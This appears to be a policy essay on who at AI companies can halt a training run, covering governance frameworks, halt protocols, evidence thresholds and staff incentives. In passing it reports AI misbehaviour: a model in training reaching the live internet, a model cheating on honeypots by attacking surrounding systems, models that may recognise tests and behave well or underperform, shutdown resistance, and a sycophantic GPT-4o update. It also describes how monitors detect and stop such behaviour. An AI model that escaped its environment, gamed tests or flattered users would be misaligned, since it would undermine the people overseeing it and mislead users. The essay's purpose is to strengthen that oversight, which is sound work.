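Under OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the chief executive or someone they designate makes "all final decisions", including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it.

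OpenAI's board has more power. It can reverse a decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* in September 2024 that the committee could also delay launches over safety concerns. But directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about, and they are badly placed to stop a training run within minutes.

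These arrangements are changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it moved from there to release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews, and the board committee may oversee them. Required reviews help by keeping a model at its current stage until someone approves the next one, but they do less about a hazard that appears partway through a stage.

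At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework, make the "ultimate determination" on development and deployment plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no rule for a disagreement between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could block a launch that the chief executive wanted. Anthropic needs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company, to approve its risk report only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

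Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

Staff at these companies have the right to report concerns, but executives make the final decision. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident, along with automated monitoring and user complaints. Response teams then decide what to do. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and sends any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member.

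Executives sometimes stop work, as OpenAI's did when they paused training. The company said that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. So a leading developer can withstand a pause of weeks, at least when its executives want one, but nobody has shown that staff could force a pause that executives oppose.

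### What became of the promise to halt

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They voluntarily promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. They also agreed to assign responsibility for keeping this promise, but they did not agree on who inside a company would call a halt.

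Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

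Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
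- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and poor safeguards, which may be when a halt is most needed. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But that leaves the decision to the people who run the company, and an engineer cannot require them to pause.

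OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

Who can call a halt matters more when a developer's promise to halt is weaker. Anthropic's old policy had a rule to stop if a model crossed a threshold without the required protections, and an engineer who saw this happen could point to that rule. Under the new policy, she would often have to persuade executives who are also thinking about competitors.

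### Seven candidates

The speeds in this table are rough judgments for a company that has prepared for halts.

| Who calls the halt | What they see | How fast they can act | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Their own work and whatever the company shares | Minutes, once they hear of a problem | Their manager |
| Technical staff on the project | Logs, test results and odd behaviour as it happens | Minutes | The project's managers |
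| Duty officer | What staff and monitors pass on | Minutes, at any hour | Whoever appoints them |
| Elected safety delegate | What colleagues tell them | Hours | The staff who elected them |
| Safety team with a veto | Test results and safety cases | Days, or at a scheduled review | Executives, unless the board appoints its head |
| Launch poll | Each participant's own area | Only when someone holds a poll | Each participant's manager |
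| Automatic monitor | Behaviour that its designers anticipated | Seconds to minutes | Whoever sets its rules |

Extending the right to every employee would follow the offshore rule most closely, but an accountant at an AI company will rarely learn of anything that warrants a halt. Project staff see far more, but they work for the managers whose schedule a halt would disrupt.

Employees could elect delegates with the power to call a halt, so that management does not choose who holds it. Norway's Working Environment Act lets an elected safety representative halt work that puts employees' lives or health in immediate danger, until the labour inspectorate decides whether it may continue. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses from the halt. An AI company would have to widen the definition of danger to include danger to the public, and give the delegate access to restricted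 projects. Even then, a delegate would mostly hear of hazards second-hand. Delegates might be most useful to colleagues who have seen a hazard but are afraid to call a halt themselves.

A safety team understands the evidence better than anyone, but executives can reorganise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a veto is not secure if executives can remove it by reorganising the team that holds it. The board could appoint the team's head, who could then be removed only with the board's consent. As a further safeguard, *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on that decision going through.

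A launch poll suits releases and other decisions that a company can schedule. It would fit any of the checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes throughout development, including those before and after pretraining, but she would instead have a board approve each step by a supermajority. Several directors would have to object to block a step, whereas one worried team leader is enough in a poll. Neither method would help if a problem arose overnight in the middle of a training run.

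Software can call a halt faster than people can, and no one has to risk their career to do it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a job's access to its model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If that system breaks down, no research job connected to it can get output from a model, so a breakdown also causes a halt.

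The 35 seconds start only once someone or something has decided to stop, so detection and review now take most of the time. A company could save the review time by letting the monitor stop any job that makes an outside connection. However, cutting off a model's output would not stop a pretraining run, which does not depend on that output. A monitor also misses whatever its designers did not anticipate, and a manager who finds the alarms annoying can make it less sensitive.

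No candidate does well on all three counts, so a company should divide the authority. Project staff and the monitor should be able to trigger an initial halt at any time, and a duty officer should carry out the halts that staff call. The safety team and the other participants in a poll should each be able to block the move to the next stage.

### Contractors and staff outside the project

The right to call a halt should depend on access to the model, regardless of who employs the person. A contractor hired to attack a model before release may be the first to find out what it can do. OpenAI screens and trains both contractors and employees to guard against insider threats, but its Preparedness Framework invites concerns from "any employee". Hastings-Woodhouse found that some US government agencies also close their dissent channels to contractors, and she favors opening an AI project's channel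 to contractors.

Staff without access to a restricted project are a harder case, because a company is likely to restrict its most dangerous work to the fewest people. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic now promises complete reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The change is understandable, since wide circulation makes leaks more likely, but fewer people can now check whether the company should stop.

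A company could partly make up for this by putting someone from outside the chain of command on every restricted project, with full access and the right to halt it. Everyone else could file a pause request, which someone with access would have to answer within a few hours. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests such requests as an alternative to immediate halts for projects where sabotage is a concern. Pause requests seem better suited to people who suspect a hazard but cannot look at the evidence.

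Somebody has to be obliged to answer a request to halt. She distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a concern from channels that have to resolve it. Her model for the second kind is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. The panel members ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal the decision. She would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

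### From a junior engineer's alarm to the board

Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol for a government project is the most detailed proposal for letting junior staff halt a training run:

1. A member of the technical staff suspects an extreme and imminent danger. The model may be trying to break out of its training environment, for example, or may have crossed a threshold that the project set in advance. However junior she is, she may halt the run immediately.
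2. She tells one designated contact, who carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role. During their turn they do not interact with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate them.
3. Within the hour, she sends a written justification to the teams responsible for internal compliance and risk monitoring.
4. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
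5. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who has to approve it. The board has the final say on whether to extend it or resume training.

A company could leave out the government official and keep the rest. The engineer could then halt a large run for about an hour without review, which would cost the $200,000 to $300,000 estimated earlier. That is a large sum for one junior employee to spend, but a small part of the cost of the run.

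The contact is the weak point because an engineer whose contact can refuse has only made a request. The contact should therefore have no discretion over the initial halt, and a deputy should cover when the contact is asleep or unreachable. Keeping the contact away from the model could be awkward at a company whose staff use it for everyday work, since a senior engineer would have to do without it for the whole shift. The protocol also doesn't specify what happens if the hour passes and nobody senior has replied. The halt should continue, because otherwise managers could end it by ignoring their messages.

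Hastings-Woodhouse offers an encouraging precedent for getting a warning from a junior engineer to the board in a few hours. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. Any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it, much as one contact would carry out every halt. In its first year the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. But CRITIC carried only warnings, which did not require the president to stop anything.

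### How many people should hold the right?

Giving the right to several people makes a halt more likely, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose five engineers see the same hazard, and each independently has a 20% chance of calling a halt. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of a halt is about 67%, compared with 20% if only one engineer had seen the hazard. In general, with *n* observers who each act independently with probability *p*, the chance of a halt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

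The engineers probably won't decide independently. Each may assume that someone more senior will speak up, or take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. If waiting for one another halves each engineer's probability of acting from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a halt falls to 41%. If it lowers each probability to about 0.044, the five together are no more likely to stop the run than a lone engineer with a probability of 0.2. Shared evidence has a similar effect, because one misleading test result may lead all five to decide against a halt.

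In an experiment published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley measured the effect of waiting for others to act by letting smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. Someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three, compared with the 98% expected if each person had acted independently at the same rate. There were only eight groups, so the 38% is rough, but the gap is very large.

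Giving more people the right to halt is therefore an unreliable remedy for hesitation, and it also adds mistaken halts. Giving one person the explicit duty to decide may help more. Suppose the five engineers each act with probability 0.1, and a duty officer who has seen the same evidence acts with probability 0.5 because there is nobody else to wait for. If these six decisions are independent, the chance of a halt rises from 41% to about 70%. A launch poll can also reduce the waiting, because whoever runs it asks each participant by name and does not count silence as a yes.

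## How strong must the evidence be?

The evidence for a short halt can be weak. Suppose an engineer thinks a training run has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and that stopping it for a day would halve the expected damage. She should stop it, even though the run would almost certainly not have caused a disaster. A month-long halt needs much stronger evidence because it costs much more.

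### Comparing the cost with the harm

Let *p* be the probability that serious harm follows if the work continues, *L* the size of that harm in dollars, *e* the share of the expected harm that a halt would avert, and *C* the cost of the halt. The expected harm is *p* × *L*, so the halt is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the threshold, the probability at which the halt just pays for itself:

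*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In the earlier example, a day's halt left up to $7.2 million of rented chips idle. If the harm would cost $10 billion and the halt would avert half of it, the threshold is 7.2 million / 5 billion, or about 0.14% (roughly one chance in 700). A company that called 700 such halts would spend about $5 billion. It could expect 699 of them to look like mistakes and one to address a real hazard, where halving the $10 billion loss would save the same $5 billion.

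The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
| Halt lasts one hour and costs $300,000 | 0.006% |
| Halt lasts 30 days and costs $216 million in idle chips | 4.3% |
| Halt lasts 30 days and also loses $1 billion of business | 24% |
| Harm is $1 billion | 1.4% |
| Harm is $100 billion | 0.014% |
| Halt averts only 5% of the harm | 1.4% |

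A halt can interrupt harm that is already under way. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm unless somebody uses the time to find and fix the problem. The share averted, *e*, is therefore high when agents are breaking into another company's computers, and low when an engineer has a vague unease that nobody knows how to check. Good evidence raises *p*, and it also raises *e* by showing the reviewers where to look.

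This is also why the rule would not have a company halt every day. Someone who fears AI in general may put the chance of disaster above 0.14% on any given morning, but stopping one run until the next morning would barely lower that chance.

An alarm can justify a day's halt even if nearly all such alarms are false. Suppose one training run in 1,000 has a serious hazard, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the hazardous runs and 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct, but that is still about twelve times the 0.14% threshold for a day's halt.

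### When the inputs are guesses

The cost of a short halt is the only one of the four inputs that the company can estimate with any confidence. An honest engineer might put *p* anywhere from 0.01% to 1% and *L* anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. If the halt would avert half the harm, its expected benefit is then between $50,000 and $500 million. The halt costs $7.2 million, so she could defend either halting or continuing. A manager who wants to continue, or a colleague who is already frightened, can choose figures within these ranges to justify the decision they prefer.

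This gets worse when the possible harm is very large. If *L* is $10 trillion, the threshold for a day's halt falls to about one in 700,000. Nobody can tell a hazard with that probability from one ten times less likely, particularly without past cases to count. With a large enough *L*, almost any disaster scenario would justify a halt.

The formula is therefore more useful to a company writing its rules than to an engineer who has to decide quickly during an incident. The company can debate the inputs in advance and turn the result into instructions, such as to stop any run in which an agent reaches the open internet. It can also check which conclusions hold even if its estimates are wrong. An hour's halt is justified across most of the plausible range of inputs, but the case for a month's halt depends heavily on the estimates.

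### More evidence for longer halts

The standard of evidence should rise with the length of the halt. For the first few hours, a reasonable concern should be enough. The engineer should have to describe what she saw and why it worries her, but not show that she is right. A halt of several days should require documented evidence, such as logs, a repeated test and a second person's review of both. Anything longer should require a full assessment of the hazard, including the evidence against it. Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol is structured similarly, although she is more specific about who must approve a longer pause than about what evidence they must see.

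OpenAI adopted a version of the first step in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. Anything suspicious goes to more expensive automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and, where available, its written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

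Doubt therefore counts in favour of stopping. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity, so an agent could work for an hour before anyone pauses it.

If the standard of evidence for keeping a halt in place rises over time, managers can end the halt by doing nothing. An engineer who called a halt and must produce better evidence by Thursday may be unable to do so if her manager denies her the logs or the staff to rerun a test. The company should therefore have to investigate, and the halt should continue until it has. Some hazards will still be unclear after a full assessment, and the people who decide on restarting will have to settle whether the remaining doubt counts for or against it.

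### Reasonable belief and the GPT-4o update

Four existing standards could supply the details. The least demanding is a worker's reasonable belief, which the American right to refuse dangerous work uses in a narrow form. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a similar choice in whistleblower law, which protects federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. Such a danger would be difficult to prove for AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. She cites a proposal to protect anyone with a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The same wording would work for an initial halt. The engineer would have to consider both the danger and whether stopping would help, without having to quantify either.

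Reasonable belief has the advantage of covering hazards that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI faced such a hazard in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on most automated tests. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch felt its behaviour was slightly off.

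The problem was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. No tester had explicitly flagged it, though some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model's replies endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call".

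OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test had the same weakness. People who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly, so their approval was no evidence against flattery. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

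OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It also started adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

The case supports letting staff call a short halt on an impression, because a few days' delay to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm. But people remember the case because the testers were right. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and their unease is weak evidence if they feel it before every launch.

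### Thresholds fixed in advance and the Astra decision

If the threshold is fixed in advance, staff don't have to argue about impressions, because an engineer need only point to the score. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability substantially lower than the one for halting, so that leaders hear about a problem before they have to halt work.

Someone still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. *The Law of Stop* finds that even AI laws with a threshold for intervention often leave this decision to the company that would have to stop. Test results may also be ambiguous for weeks, and a company that waits for certainty will keep training or using the model in the meantime.

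OpenAI faced such ambiguity in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was developing. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment.

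With an ordinary threshold, work continues until a test shows that the model has crossed it. OpenAI instead acted when the evidence suggested that Astra might have crossed the threshold but didn't settle whether it had. Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" standard would restrict every model, because no test can completely exclude a capability. The standard is workable only if it requires some positive evidence first, which OpenAI had for Astra.

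OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Perez notes that OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, yet development continued. In OpenAI's defence, it had not yet found that Astra was at that level. But the promise then has little force, because a company can announce that it is uncertain, restrict some of the work and continue the rest.

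Further testing supported the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

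OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspicion to that conclusion. If its rule had required a firm finding first, Astra could have stayed under looser controls for most of August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its cyber capabilities. But OpenAI judged its own model throughout, and executives with a tighter deadline could have read the early results differently.

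### Making the developer show that work is safe

A stricter standard would stop work unless the developer can show that the work is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this approach from industries such as nuclear power, where US regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. She proposes that an AI project's technical teams present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before each new stage.

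This standard would make halting much easier for staff, because an engineer would only have to point out that the safety case relies on a test nobody has run, not prove that the model is dangerous. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. A company that applied the standard strictly might have to stop frontier training for years. Few executives would agree to that, and even supporters of a right to halt may want a less demanding standard.

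OpenAI applied a milder version in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained on a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence about how the models behaved. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Waiting for evidence in favour of going ahead, as the company did, suits a scheduled step better than a sudden hazard.

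A duty to show safety also depends on evidence that the developer itself produces. Anthropic's current policy acknowledges that, once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the risk analysis and may be able to obscure the evidence. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards". Perez considers this a poor response because a higher standard does not help if the system under assessment can tamper with the evidence.

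### How clinical trials guard against noise

Medical researchers have long had to decide when early signs of harm justify stopping a trial. In many drug trials, an independent board called a data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, should continue, change or stop the trial. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, strongly recommends such a board when participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

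The board's independence matters because a sponsor that sees a promising or worrying trend may change how it runs the trial. Under the FDA's 2006 guidance, only the board and the statisticians who prepare its reports should normally see how the treatment groups compare. Board members should have no serious financial interest in the result, and people with strong views about the treatment may also be unsuitable. A written charter sets out the board's procedures, and the researchers choose their statistical approach before anyone sees the comparisons.

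The standard of evidence has to be settled early because results fluctuate. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result is more likely to make this error. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, the error rate rose above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four.

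The remedy is to require a more extreme result at the early looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, describes a study that checked its results halfway through and again at the end. The researchers could stop for benefit at halfway only if chance would produce a difference that large no more than about 0.3% of the time. At the end, the threshold was 4.8%. Other trials use one strict limit throughout. In the rehabilitation trial described in *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way*, the board could recommend stopping if serious adverse events in the treated group exceeded those in the control group by three standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time.

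These limits guide the board but do not bind it. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* advises boards never to rely on them in isolation. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that the FDA considers the threshold for stopping usually lower for harm than for benefit.

AI developers face the same problem when they test repeatedly. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and a team runs it on 50 checkpoints. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To address this, the team can rerun the test with fresh questions before extending the halt.

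But it should not copy the strict early limits for an initial halt. Ending a trial early can leave doctors without a reliable answer about the treatment, whereas a training run can resume from its checkpoint the same afternoon. Limits as strict as a trial's make more sense for long halts, but only up to a point. The board for a trial of speech therapies was to look for "proof beyond reasonable doubt", according to *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*. In the example above, a month's halt is worth the cost of idle chips at a probability of just over 4%, so a company that waited for such proof would miss most of the halts it ought to call.

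The FDA's draft also distinguishes between two kinds of evidence, and the distinction applies well to AI. A single case of a rare reaction, such as the skin disease Stevens-Johnson syndrome, may be enough to implicate a drug. A single heart attack in an elderly patient is not enough, because some elderly patients would have had one anyway, so the board has to compare whole groups. Similarly, one agent breaking out of its test environment is enough to stop a run, but a gradual rise in a model's knowledge of biology shows up only across many tests. A developer has no untreated control group for that comparison, and the best substitute is usually an earlier model.

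When a trial is too short for a board to meet often enough to be useful, the draft suggests scheduled pauses before each dose increase. A developer could likewise pause before each large increase in computing power or in an agent's access. These boards only make recommendations, so a developer cannot copy the power to halt from them.

### When a model may recognise the test

All four standards rely on tests to some extent, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It might avoid misconduct that it would commit elsewhere, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. If so, a reassuring result lowers *p* by less than it appears to.

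Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 90% of such models without ever flagging a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%, which is below the 0.14% threshold for a day's halt. Now suppose that half the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a model that passes still has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous. That is nearly four times the threshold, so the team should halt even though the model passed.

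Astra's test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks along with "honeypots", which were opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model cheated this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may well be better behaved, but it could also have scored zero because it was better at spotting honeypots, as a more capable model may be.

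Models that recognize a test can also look worse than they are. Perez notes that models in the shutdown-resistance experiments often suspect a test, so their misconduct may be weak evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. When deciding whether to halt for a few hours, a company should still give bad results more weight than good ones, because checking a false alarm takes little time. Before relying on a good result, the company should compare it with logs of the model's everyday work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

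## Would staff who face no danger themselves and own shares stop the work?

A short halt would barely affect the value of an AI engineer's shares, so they give her little reason not to call one. A long halt could cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars if it frightens investors, and her colleagues would lose money too. She also has much less to gain personally than a rig worker, who protects himself by stopping a dangerous job.

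### Protecting strangers

A deckhand who stops a lift because of a frayed sling may save his own life or a friend's, while an engineer who stops a training run mostly protects strangers. In the earlier example, a one-day halt halved a 1 in 500 chance of a $10 billion disaster, an expected benefit of $10 million. If the harm would fall evenly on 300 million people, the engineer's share of that benefit is about three cents.

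The contrast with offshore work is only partial. The offshore rule also covers stops that protect only other people or the sea, and AI staff would themselves die in a disaster that killed everyone. The Irish Times quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%.

Even so, an engineer's fear for her own life gives her little reason to call any particular halt. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Her own risk of death falls by one in a million, about as much as if she skipped a long drive. Across eight billion people, the same halt saves 8,000 lives on average, so her reason for calling it would have to be concern for other people.

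Some staff seem to care enough to stop the work. Workers urged executives to pause while OpenAI and Anthropic were planning stock market listings, so the prospect of wealth did not silence everyone. But the article drew on about a dozen employees, too few to show how common their view is. Asking an executive to pause also takes less courage than stopping your colleagues' work yourself.

### Shares and listings in late 2026

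Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put Anthropic employees' combined holdings at about $232 billion, or $44 million for each of 5,300 people. More than half of their shares were options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

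The average is misleading because early employees own so much. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cited a model-based estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, that as many as 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. That would put the typical employee at around $10 million. Another firm, Sacra, also used a model and estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had even $1 million in shares they fully owned.

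Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and many must wait 60 days.

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on occasional share sales the company arranges. In August it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported that by November investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, and that its stock awards to staff had cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter.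 OpenAI has delayed its listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

### What a halt could cost one employee

Suppose an engineer owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its approximate value at the listing price. She owns 1/150,000 of the company, so if investors lower its value by exactly what a halt costs, she bears that fraction of the cost. The table uses the earlier estimates for idle chips and lost business, and ignores tax.

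| Halt | Loss to the company | Loss on $10 million of shares | Loss on $44 million of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, idle chips only | $7.2 million | $48 | $211 |
| 30 days, idle chips and $1 billion of lost business | $1.2 billion | $8,100 | $36,000 |
| Any halt that makes the share price fall 5% | $75 billion | $500,000 | $2.2 million |

The last row is the most worrying. Investors might treat a month's halt as a sign that the company is falling behind, especially if it stops work on automating AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models can improve AI themselves. A 5% fall would not be unusual. The shares fell 9% on their second day of trading, from a close of $97.17 to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

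Failing to halt can also cost shareholders money. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could harm its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident that would halve the share price, and a month's halt would cut that chance to 0.5%. The halt would then be worth $25,000 to the engineer on average, about three times what it costs her in the second row.

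But she benefits only if she still owns the shares when the incident would have happened. An employee about to sell has a reason to keep quiet until the sale, so the riskiest time is probably the few weeks before a listing, a buyback or a date when staff may start selling. Anthropic's rule about scheduling sales in advance should help later, because an engineer who learns of a hazard cannot rush to sell before anyone calls a halt.

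A staff member who could stop the work may be deterred more by her colleagues' losses than by her own. A 5% fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's employees about $11.6 billion in total, and she would have to go on working with them. Even colleagues who plan to give shares away might object, because their charities would lose money. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares (those they fully own) to charity, and that the company will add three times the amount pledged. If it matches in shares, a $5 million pledge is worth $20 million to the charity, and a 5% fall would cost the charity $1 million.

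Wealth can also make staff more willing to stop the work. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose her job over a halt, provided the company cannot take her vested shares away.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Two studies of fraud at other companies give some idea of how money affects people who discover a problem at work. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, exposed under 7%.

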